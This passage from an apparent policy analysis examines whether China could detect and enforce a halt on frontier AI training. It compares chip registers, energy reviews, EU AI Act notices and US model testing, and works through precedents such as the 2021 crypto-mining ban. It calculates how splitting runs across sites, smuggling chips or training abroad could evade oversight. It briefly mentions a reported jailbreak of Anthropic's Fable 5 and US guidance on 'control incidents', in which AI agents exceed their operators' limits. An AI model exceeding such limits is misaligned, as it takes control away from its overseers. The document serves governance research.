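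The rule is stricter for data centers built with public money. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new projects with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Beijing has not published the guidance, but the reported ban on purchases by state-owned companies is consistent with it.

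Nvidia still reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. On November 17, Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

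In late November 2026, Beijing still discourages Nvidia purchases but allows exceptions, and it has published no general rule. Case-by-case approval can help the government keep track of computing, because a company that needs permission has to identify itself and state how many chips it wants. Beijing can therefore know who holds most of the H200s that entered openly. Its customs officers also control the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, enough for about 18 simultaneous training runs, each using 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days.

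### How large a run looks to officials

The number of chips in a training run follows from the amount of computation and the time allowed:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (seconds × FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved)

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in China's draft export catalogue, would need about 33,000 chips if it lasted 100 days and each chip averaged 35 percent of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips run below their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At 1.4 kW each, the chips would draw about 46 MW.

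An energy reviewer would count a full year of consumption, which comes to just under 50,000 tonnes of standard coal. In Zhejiang, the city would therefore review the project on the province's behalf. The province itself would review a slightly larger site.

The Ascend 910C, a Huawei chip that Chinese companies have used widely since 2025, has a peak of about 0.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If it draws 1.5 kW, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, the same run needs about 41,000 chips and 62 MW at 35 percent of peak. The Decoder reported that Chinese companies could make chips for running models but lacked the technology to train large ones, so 35 percent may be too high. At 25 percent, the run needs 58,000 chips and 87 MW. A run on Chinese chips is easier to find because it needs a bigger site.

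Splitting the run makes it harder to find. The table applies Zhejiang's draft thresholds to each site.

| Run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | Chips per site | Load per site | Energy per site per year | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia-class chips, one site | 33,000 | 46 MW | 50,000 tonnes | City, for the province |
| Ascend 910C at 35%, one site | 41,000 | 62 MW | 67,000 tonnes | Province |
| Ascend 910C at 25%, one site | 58,000 | 87 MW | 93,000 tonnes | Province |
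| Nvidia-class chips, five sites | 6,600 | 9.3 MW | Just under 10,000 tonnes | City |
| Nvidia-class chips, fifty sites | 660 | 0.93 MW | Just under 1,000 tonnes | Below county level |

If a run were split across five sites, five different cities could each review a project of ordinary size, with no reason to suspect a joint run. If it were split across fifty, each site would fall below the lowest level in the Zhejiang draft. The sites might still face some review, because earlier rules excused a project from a separate energy report only if it also used less than 5 million kWh a year, and each site would use about 8 million.

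Splitting training between cities would make it less efficient, because the chips must constantly exchange results and links between cities are much slower than cables within one hall. If the split cut the chips' share of peak performance from 35 to 25 percent, the developer would need 46,000 chips, and five sites would draw 13 MW each. It would then need seven sites to bring each one's energy use back under 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent. Training one model across fifty sites would be far harder, and each site would still exceed MIIT's threshold of 100 standard racks, so the owners would have to register all of them.

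Energy review would probably miss a run at the 10²⁴ ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. Over 100 days, such a run needs about 330 chips and less than half a megawatt, equivalent to about 500 tonnes of coal a year. MIIT's register would list the building if the owner reported it, because 330 chips fill the equivalent of about 185 standard racks. If the chips were split evenly between two sites, each would fall below the register's limit.

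National totals are too coarse to help at either scale. China had 1,882 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026 (one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS), according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The 10²⁶ run would occupy 33 EFLOPS, less than 2 percent of the total. The 28 percent of capacity that MIIT was not monitoring in June could hold about 16 such runs at once. China's computing facilities used 170 billion kWh in 2025, about 1.6 percent of the country's electricity, according to the newspaper 中国电子报 (2026). The site in the example would use about 0.4 billion kWh if it ran all year.

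### Smuggled chips

Owners of smuggled chips have reason to leave them off survey forms, because Beijing discourages foreign chips and a leaked record could lead American investigators to the supplier. The Decoder mentions reports that DeepSeek smuggled Nvidia chips on a massive scale. If the reports are true, one of the developers most important to a halt may own hardware that is missing from Beijing's chip counts.

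Electricity use can reveal smuggled chips. A site that reports 2,000 Chinese chips should draw about 3 MW, so a meter reading of 10 MW would need an explanation. Officials can catch the mismatch only if someone compares the grid company's readings with MIIT's survey. The check also fails when the owner reports a plausible number of chips but gives the wrong type.

### Training abroad

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. This threshold suggests that some providers had been getting about half or more of their revenue from Chinese customers.

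Chinese electricity meters, energy reviews and government surveys cover only sites inside China, so they would miss a Chinese developer's training run in a rented hall in Malaysia. The foreign cloud provider and its government are better placed to notice it. Beijing might see payments leaving the country or an export registration, and it can also ask the company, whose engineers and managers are mostly in China. To stop such runs, a halt order would have to bind Chinese developers wherever the chips they use are located.

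### Idle and misreported capacity

Chinese data centers have a lot of spare room. The 2024 plan aimed for owners to fill at least 60 percent of their racks on average by the end of 2025, which would have allowed up to 40 percent to stay empty. Idle chips matter more than empty racks, because a developer can put idle chips to work within days and they may attract little attention beforehand.

Reported chip use can be misleading. Xiamen's manual defines a center's overall chip use as the share of its capacity it has rented out, so a center that leases half its capacity reports 50 percent even if the customers never switch their machines on. Only the separate hourly data for each customer would show whether the chips were running. Operators also have reasons to misreport. One that wants subsidies or new building permits may exaggerate its capacity and the demand for it, while one with smuggled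 chips will understate what it has.

### Military sites

The surveys and the register cover telecom operators, cloud companies and other civilian owners. Earlier energy rules let projects involving state secrets go ahead without a separate energy report. The civilian ministries may therefore know little about computing at military bases, although the central leadership could demand the information from the armed forces.

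Civilian and military computing are also hard to separate. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) describes an October 2026 purchase by a university with deep ties to the People's Liberation Army. The purchase evaded an American blacklist but may have complied with Beijing's guidance, which reportedly allowed exceptions for university laboratories. Reporters found it in procurement records, so an official could have found it too. A purchase through a secret military budget would leave no such record.

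### Load without purpose

Even with complete and accurate power readings, inspectors cannot tell what the computing is for. Unexplained power use can lead them to hidden machines, as it did after the 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining, but a declared AI data center normally uses a lot of power.

The daily pattern helps only when a site trains models or serves customers, but not both. A developer can use most of its chips to serve customers by day and move them to training as demand falls after midnight. The site's electricity use and overall chip use then stay nearly constant. Training on the same 33,000 chips for only eight hours a day would roughly triple the length of the run, from 100 days to most of a year.

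## Comparison with American and European tools

Chinese officials can often tell how busy a data center is, but no published rule requires its owner to tell them which model it is training. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act requires developers to report very large training runs to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, but the Commission has no live data on chip use. The United States ordered similar reports in October 2023 but abandoned the plan in January 2025. Its federal government now depends mainly on voluntary agreements with a few companies, and some states have added their own laws.

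The table rates all three governments on the first four of the six questions. The ratings reflect what officials probably learn in practice, which can be more or less than the law entitles them to.

| Question | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the developer? | Good. Filing is compulsory for public services, but the list does not single out the largest developers | Good. There is no federal register, but the leading companies are few and in regular contact with officials | Good. Developers must report models above 10²⁵ FLOP if they offer them in the EU |
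| Where is the computing? | Fairly good. Owners must report sites and chips, and part of the monitoring is live, but smuggled chips can escape it | Patchy. Records are spread among states, cities and power companies, and federal licenses cover only exported chips | Patchy. Larger data centers report once a year, and sites outside the EU do not report |
| Is a run in progress? | Poor. There is no established duty to report a run, though power and chip use give hints | Poor. There has been no federal reporting duty since 2025 | Fair. A report may be due before training ends, but officials can hardly check it |
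| What can the finished model do? | Fair. Testing before launch is compulsory but concentrates on forbidden content | Fair. Testing covers dangerous skills but is voluntary | Fair. Developers must test, and officials gained enforcement powers in August 2026 |

### Developers

Few companies can afford a frontier training run, so all three governments can name most of the relevant developers. The CAC's list is the longest, but it doesn't distinguish frontier laboratories from companies that have fine-tuned someone else's model.

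The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission can add a model that nobody reported, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it must first learn that the model exists.

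The rules for models built on another company's model are clearer in Europe than in China, which has no numerical threshold for when fine-tuning produces a new model. The European Commission's July guidelines (2025) treat a company that modifies another's model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original.

Article 2 of the Act also covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). Epoch AI estimates that training the largest released Chinese model took about twice as many FLOP as the European threshold. If its developer offers that model in the EU, it must report the model's training compute to EU regulators. The CAC's published requirements do not include this figure. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a Chinese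 company has complied with the EU rule, because developers send these reports through a confidential online platform.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers much the same companies and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois's laws on AI in hiring and psychotherapy regulate how AI is used and would not help anyone find a training run.

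### Computing sites

China has stronger tools than the United States or Europe for locating and monitoring AI computing sites. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology registers sites as small as about 250 kW and monitors most of the country's AI computing capacity in real time, and state-owned companies sell the sites their electricity.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report to a European database every year. A site of that size could hold about 400 AI chips. The reports cover energy, water and general server capacity. A training run of several months could begin and end between two reports.

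In the United States, a company building a data center deals with local planners, state environmental regulators and the power company. Many of the resulting records are public, but no federal agency combines them into a register like MIIT's. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 would have partly filled this gap. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly 100,000 H100 chips.

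The US government has also tried to learn who rents American computers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office in January 2025. Centers connected to Xiamen's computing platform are already asked to identify every customer.

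Chip export licensing gives the US government better records, though mostly of chips sold abroad. Companies must apply to the Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China, so the department learns who is buying them and how many. Every Chinese company cleared in May 2026 could buy enough H200s for two simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. Sales within the United States need no license, so the department may have a clearer record of the H200s approved for Alibaba than of those in an American company's newest data center.

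Neither the American license records nor the Chinese surveys are likely to show smuggled chips. The United States investigates this smuggling to enforce its export controls, so its agents may know about some Chinese clusters that MIIT does not.

### Training runs

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or after it learns that the model will pass that threshold. The Commission can therefore be notified while training is still under way. Companies reserve chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main phase of training begins.

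Suppose a company plans a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,500 H100-class chips, which would take 100 days at 35 percent of peak speed. If it finishes its estimate on the day the run starts, its report to the Commission is due by day 14. The run crosses the 10²⁵ threshold on about day 20. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must still track its computing use, and must notify the Commission if it later sees that the total will be higher. Any later training the developer does on the same model counts toward the total.

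The report must give the estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how the developer calculated it. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it bears the burden of proof. The guidelines strongly advise it to supply details such as the architecture, number of parameters and training techniques. A developer that contests the systemic-risk classification may therefore tell the Commission much more than one that accepts it.

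Developers must also document how much computation and time training took, but they keep most of this material themselves. According to the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published to help developers comply, the Commission's AI Office receives the documentation only on request. The office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for strictly necessary items.

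The reporting duty has four main gaps:

- Size. A run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is nine times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose for a halt, but it falls below the European threshold.
- Location. The guidelines do not require the report to identify the data center or the chips.
- Internal use. The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer planning a European launch should report during training, but one that wants the model only for its own engineers can argue that it owes nothing.
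- Defense. The European Union excluded AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes from the Act.

A developer that reports could still give a false number. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a volume from the Commission's research service, discusses how officials might verify declared and undeclared runs. Its suggestions include comparing different ways of measuring the same run, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. Chinese officials already do some cluster monitoring, though for other purposes.

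The European Commission's enforcement powers under the EU AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use them.

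The US once planned to require reports even earlier. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on FLOP limits in regulation, Biden's 2023 order would have required companies to tell the government about current or planned training above 10²⁶ FLOP and share the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents demand information from industry.

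In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed rules that would have required companies to report every quarter on activities planned for the next six months. A report due on April 15 would have covered plans through October 15, so a developer preparing a run for September would have reported it five months ahead. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

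President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*), before the Commerce Department had completed the reporting rule. His later measures have relied on voluntary cooperation and do not restore the duty to report training. A future president could use the Defense Production Act again if Congress keeps renewing it.

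California's law partly covers the period before a model's release, which the CAC's filings miss. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company could therefore have to report on a powerful model that it never released. But the law does not require it to report when it starts a training run or which data center it uses.

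China has no established duty to report training compute and, so far, nothing like the European notice. Even if the provincial filing form has a field for it, the CAC would receive the figure only after training.

### Finished models

Unlike the United States and Europe, China routinely requires developers to submit public chatbots to officials before launch. But the tests mostly cover forbidden content and could miss a model's skill at hacking or biology.

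American testers concentrate on those skills, but companies take part voluntarily. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the federal AI testing institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that it took its current name because Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

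*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of June 2, 2026, opened a second route. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, works with other agencies to develop secret tests of AI hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

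Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes this framework as "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates lasting institutions for reviewing models before release. Outsiders cannot judge the framework in detail. The administration completed it in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

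The voluntary accord that technology companies signed with the White House in September 2026 relies on company boards and auditors. On December 3, officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor for model safety by December 31. A committee of independent directors should review compliance by the end of January 2027. None of these steps requires a company to tell the government about a training run.

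Voluntary federal guidance of October 16, 2026, addresses training more directly. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it advises companies to start or resume a training run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risks. It also asks them to tell the government about "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits.

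The EU's rules are binding and address dangerous capabilities. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them for such risks. The AI Office can ask for technical documents and run its own evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Act also lets the office request access to source code, which the CAC apparently did not get when it set up its algorithm registry. In serious cases, the office can ask a developer to withdraw a model. But a developer that has met its obligations can launch a model without the office's approval, so officials may not test it until after its release.

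### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

American officials also have more influence over developers than these voluntary arrangements suggest. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the ban covered its own foreign employees and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company shut both models down for every customer.

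According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), officials were worried because a trusted partner of the government, which CNN identified as Amazon, had reported a jailbreak for Fable, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method found only minor, already known flaws, which other companies' models could also find. In the weeks before the launch, it had also tested the safeguards with the American government, the British AI Security Institute and private groups for thousands of hours in total, but this cooperation had not settled whether the model was safe enough.

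Accounts differ on whether the letter was an order. In the Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the department "asked" Anthropic to bar foreigners. Anthropic called the letter a legal directive, and Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, describe an export control rule that required American permission before any foreigner could use the models. The evidence favors an order, but officials handled it unusually informally. They sent it privately, gave no public reasons, and negotiated its end with the company's executives.

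The department eased the ban on Mythos on June 26 and lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. In return, Anthropic promised to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the company agreed to report malicious activity involving its models and that the department reserved the right to restore the controls. The government thus gained a way to get information about future models that no statute had given it.

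OpenAI's case was informal throughout. At the government's request, the company limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI complied but objected to making this the normal procedure.

Both cases resemble Chinese practice in some ways. Beijing also sent its instructions on Nvidia chips privately and began model testing without a clear legal basis. But the American measures concerned access to finished models and did not require either company to stop training. Ghaffary and Eastland also report doubts about whether export controls can regulate access to AI models at all, and an American company could raise those doubts in court. Washington's informal power may therefore be less dependable than it looked in June.

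### Does Beijing know more or less?

Whether Beijing knows more than Washington and Brussels depends largely on which question matters most.

China has better information than the United States or Europe about where computing takes place. Barnett and colleagues regard knowing where the chips are as the minimum for any halt, and of the three, only China has counted its chips nationwide. American or European officials would have to start by collecting records from many separate bodies. The Chinese figures are incomplete, but a partial survey is much more useful to an inspector than none.

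If a halt is defined by what finished models can do, the Chinese, American and European tools are roughly comparable. China's tests are compulsory but mostly don't cover dangerous abilities. The United States does test for these abilities, but only with developers' consent. The EU has legal access to models but little experience of using it. In all three places, officials may learn about a dangerous ability only shortly before release or after it. Each government could improve its existing system. For example, the CAC could add questions on hacking to its tests, and Congress could make the American tests compulsory.

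China has less visibility into training runs than the EU does. An honest developer that plans a European launch will tell the EU the size of a large run before it ends. A Chinese developer has no known duty to tell the CAC, and it may train on smuggled chips or in a rented data center abroad. The EU's advantage applies only to very large models, and DeepSeek-R1 would have been too small to trigger the European reporting duty.

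For a halt, the first of these arguments seems the strongest. Most frontier runs take place in the United States and China, where the Commission has no inspectors and no electricity readings, so it would usually have to rely on what the developer reports. The European notice works well for companies that obey the law, but a company secretly breaking a halt would not send one. Detecting it requires independent evidence from the machines, and China already collects more of this than the United States or the EU. China could also copy the European duty fairly quickly by adding a compute estimate to its existing forms, while the United States and the EU would need years to build a register of sites and connect it to live data.

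## Whether Beijing could enforce a halt at home

A register of chips would help officials find a training run, but they would still have to make the developer stop. No government is known to have forced its AI companies to stop training, so the best evidence comes from cases where Beijing ordered technology companies or computer owners to stop other activities.

### The 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining

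Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running specialized computers that race to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle. China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining power was already falling before Beijing cracked down on the industry, from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Bitcoin Mining Dominance Was Slipping Before the Crackdown Started*.

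In May 2021 a State Council committee on financial stability announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. Inner Mongolia and Sichuan, where electricity was cheap, ordered mines to close within weeks. By June 27 the computing power used for mining worldwide had dropped to 57 exahashes per second, less than a third of the level it regained that December, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Miners can disguise where their machines are, but doing so wouldn't lower the world total, so Chinese miners must have switched off a great many machines in little more than a month.

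The detailed national rules came later, in a notice dated September 3, 2021 from the NDRC, the People's Bank of China and nine other bodies. The notice forbade new mines, told existing ones to wind down, and barred power companies, including small hydropower stations, from supplying them, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). Financial institutions had to withdraw their services. Mines still winding down paid an electricity surcharge of at least 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which Inner Mongolia raised to 1 yuan and Sichuan to 2 yuan. Businesses there normally paid 0.6 to 0.8 yuan.

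The notice gave provinces overall responsibility and left cities and counties to carry it out. To make local officials take the notice seriously, Beijing decided to count the ban on new mines in their energy-saving assessments, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). In 2022 Shanghai's economy and informatization commission told data center operators to check their sites and customers for mining and to sign a pledge by June 25 that they took no part in it. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

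### How the miners came back

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share from location data supplied by mining pools, groups of miners who combine their work and split the rewards.

| Date | China's share of Bitcoin mining | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | About 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
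| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14% | Luxor, a mining services company |

The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have found or built so much hidden capacity in the month between August and September. They think it more likely that many miners never stopped, and routed their traffic through foreign servers until the danger seemed to have passed. If so, the zero figure overstated how many miners had obeyed.

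Covert mining also grew while the written ban was in force. China's share of world mining fell slightly between September and January, but the world total rose, so the Cambridge percentages imply that mining in China grew from about 30 EH/s to about 40 EH/s. Even if every hidden machine had been among the most efficient then on sale, using about 30 joules per trillion guesses, the September level would have required roughly 900 MW, about 20 times the power needed to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Miners hid the load by using off-grid electricity and spreading small operations across the country.

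Bitcoin mining was still going on in China four years after Beijing banned it in 2021. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports Luxor's estimate of 145 EH/s for late 2025, along with rumors of police raids in Xinjiang. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) attributes the revival to cheap electricity and surplus data centers. In a Reuters report reproduced by LexisNexis, a private miner in Xinjiang says the region has a lot of power it cannot send elsewhere. Beijing cracked down quickly, but local owners of spare power had a reason to undermine the ban for years afterwards.

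### Why a training run would be easier to stop, and why it might not be

Cryptocurrency mining machines work independently and need only a slow internet connection, so miners can spread them across many sites without earning less. A frontier training run is much harder to disperse. Even a 10²⁶ FLOP run split between five cities would need about 13 MW in each. Officials also know the few developers that could attempt such a run, whereas they had no list of miners.

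The comparison is much less reassuring at the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. Exceeding it takes only a few hundred chips, which draw no more power than a small mine, and officials missed or tolerated many small mines.

AI chips also have lawful uses. A Bitcoin machine can only mine, so under the mining ban an inspector who found one running had found a violation. Under a training halt, a data center could legally use the same chips to run a chatbot, so finding them running would not prove a violation, and cutting the power would take the chatbot offline too. Training would also be easier to move abroad than mining was, because an AI developer can rent chips in Malaysia and keep its engineers in Hangzhou. Miners who wanted to leave had to ship their machines to countries such as Kazakhstan, which hosted 18 percent of global mining by August 2021.

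### Two freezes on video game licenses

A company needs a license number (版号) from the state before it can charge for a video game in China. Officials have twice stopped issuing them. The first freeze began in March 2018, when a government reorganization put the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department in charge of regulating publishing, and lasted until December. The second ran from late July 2021 to April 2022. Officials published no order for either freeze. Withholding approvals took effect at once and required no inspectors.

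The number of game licenses fell from more than 9,000 in 2017 to about 2,000 in 2018, and from 755 in 2021 to 512 in 2022. Small studios with one unreleased game had no income from it, and many closed. Larger companies kept working. In August 2021, a month into the second freeze, the studio Game Science released new footage of *Black Myth: Wukong*. The game got its license in February 2024 and sold millions of copies that summer.

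Companies and players also got around the freezes. Tencent kept its unlicensed game *PUBG Mobile* online in China for more than a year by not charging for it. Chinese players could buy foreign games through the international version of the online game store Steam, and some publishers reused license numbers issued for older games.

The CAC could freeze AI approvals, as regulators did with video games, by refusing to issue new filing numbers. It could do this immediately without a new rule, but the freeze would mostly hurt newcomers because the leading developers already have filed models. To restrict those developers, the CAC would also have to block updates to filed models. Even then, they could go on training for internal use or for customers abroad. A long freeze would reduce their income and so their reasons to train, but the game studios held out for most of a year.

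### Switching off AI features during the university entrance exam

In June 2025, AI companies switched off features that could help students cheat on the *gaokao*, China's national university entrance exam, which about 13 million students take each June. Ding (2025), in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*, reported that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours, while Alibaba's Qwen would not answer questions about a photographed test paper. The features returned when the exams ended.

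It is unclear who gave the order. TechSpot reported that ByteDance's Doubao told users it had suspended answers "according to relevant requirements", which suggests an unpublished instruction. The following year, the education ministry, the CAC and the police ministry held a joint meeting on exam security, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026). The education ministry's notice on 2026 admissions calls for a clean-up of exam-related material online but does not mention AI services.

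Companies planned for restrictions before receiving formal instructions. City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 staff at Doubao expected to disable photo-based problem solving, though no official notice had arrived. A representative of the speech technology company iFlytek had also seen no concrete instruction but thought all the large models would probably impose some limit. By May 29 state television had reported that the main platforms had all agreed to restrictions.

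Compliance with the gaokao shutdown was broad but imperfect. Jiang (2025), in *AI Silenced for Gaokao in China... But There's a Catch*, found that DeepSeek refused exam questions in Chinese but answered similar ones in English. A journalist could find this lapse in minutes by typing a question, and the company could then fix it. The shutdown was also a small burden on the companies, since it lasted a few hours a day and made them look responsible.

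Companies have accepted more expensive orders too. ByteDance and Alibaba decided to remove the customizable AI characters from Doubao and Qwen before rules on humanlike chatbots took effect on July 15, 2026, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots* (2026), a news digest from DeepLearning.AI. But these were also public features, so officials could check their removal with an ordinary account, and they could not check a training halt that way.

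### Legal routes to a halt

None of China's main AI rules explicitly lets officials order a company to stop a training run. The toughest penalty that the 2023 measures on generative AI add to existing law is suspension of the service. Article 14 of the measures cites further training as an example of how a provider should correct a model that produces illegal content.

The 2023 rules on science ethics come closer to allowing a halt. A review committee can suspend or end a project it approved earlier, which could include a training run, but the developer appoints the committee. The Science and Technology Progress Law prohibits research that endangers national security or harms the public interest. It lets authorities order corrections and end publicly funded projects, which would give them more power over a state laboratory than over Alibaba.

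Beijing could also use more general powers:

| Route | What it would allow | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| State Council decision creating a training license | A ban on any unlicensed run above a set size | Unless the license is temporary, a law or regulation should follow |
| NDRC list of industries to be eliminated | An end to investment and loans, and dearer electricity | The list was designed for whole industries, so the NDRC would have to define training by size |
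| Energy-conservation review | Closing a data center that skipped the review | It gives no power over a site that passed |
| Emergency Response Law | Control of the electricity supply in a particular area | It requires an emergency and would cut off lawful users too |
| Decision of the national legislature's Standing Committee | Almost anything the leadership wants | It needs agreement at the top |

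The legislature can move quickly. In February 2020, a month after the authorities locked down Wuhan to contain COVID-19, its Standing Committee banned eating wild land animals nationwide.

The mining ban suggests that Beijing might not need a formal law to enforce a halt. The September 2021 notice was a "normative document", which ranks below laws and regulations, and it did not make mining a crime. Courts still gave it great weight. One company signed a contract in June 2020 for a Beijing firm to host its mining machines, and later claimed 5.3 million yuan for income lost in power cuts. The court held the contract void because mining wasted energy and offended public order, although the parties had signed it more than a year before the notice. By the same reasoning, a developer might be unable to recover its losses from a cloud company that cut off its access to chips to comply with a halt.

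Having no training rule would therefore slow Beijing down by days or weeks. It matters more for the wording of the order, because officials would have to decide what counts as training. Fine-tuning a filed model uses the same chips and software as a new run, and the CAC requires companies to retrain models that give forbidden answers.

### Local governments and growth targets

Local officials have money and careers invested in AI. Shenzhen pays companies for filed algorithms, and Hohhot subsidizes computing. Qian concludes from geographic clusters in the filing records that local governments use fiscal support to compete for AI companies. Officials who have paid for a data center want tenants in it and may not look closely at what those tenants run.

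Miners had this kind of protection. Before 2021, some local governments gave them tax breaks and cheap power because they believed mining brought jobs and growth. Xiao Yi, a former party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, had helped a mining company get money and electricity. The party expelled him in November 2021, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. At a meeting on November 10, 2021, the NDRC ordered local governments to take responsibility and to deal strictly with state-owned units involved in mining, according to Global Times' *China's top economic planner further regulates virtual currency mining*. The order suggests that parts of the state were still mining two months after the notice.

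National economic policy would conflict more with a training halt than it did with the ban on cryptocurrency mining. Beijing justified that ban by saying that mining used a lot of energy and contributed little to the economy, but it regards AI as a source of growth. The State Council wants larger computing clusters, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027.

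However, a halt would leave existing models in use, so factories could still install AI agents and cities could still meet their adoption targets without anyone training a larger model. Most companies would lose little. Qian found that even among China's leading developers, few concentrate on large general-purpose text models, while most pursue specialized commercial products. A small group of companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, would lose the most, along with the cities that host them.

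### Rivalry between agencies

Chinese ministries sometimes fight over who regulates an industry. In November 2009 the press regulator rejected NetEase's application to run the American online game *World of Warcraft* and told the company to stop charging players. The Ministry of Culture publicly replied that the regulator had exceeded its authority. The game stayed online while they argued, and the regulator approved it the following year.

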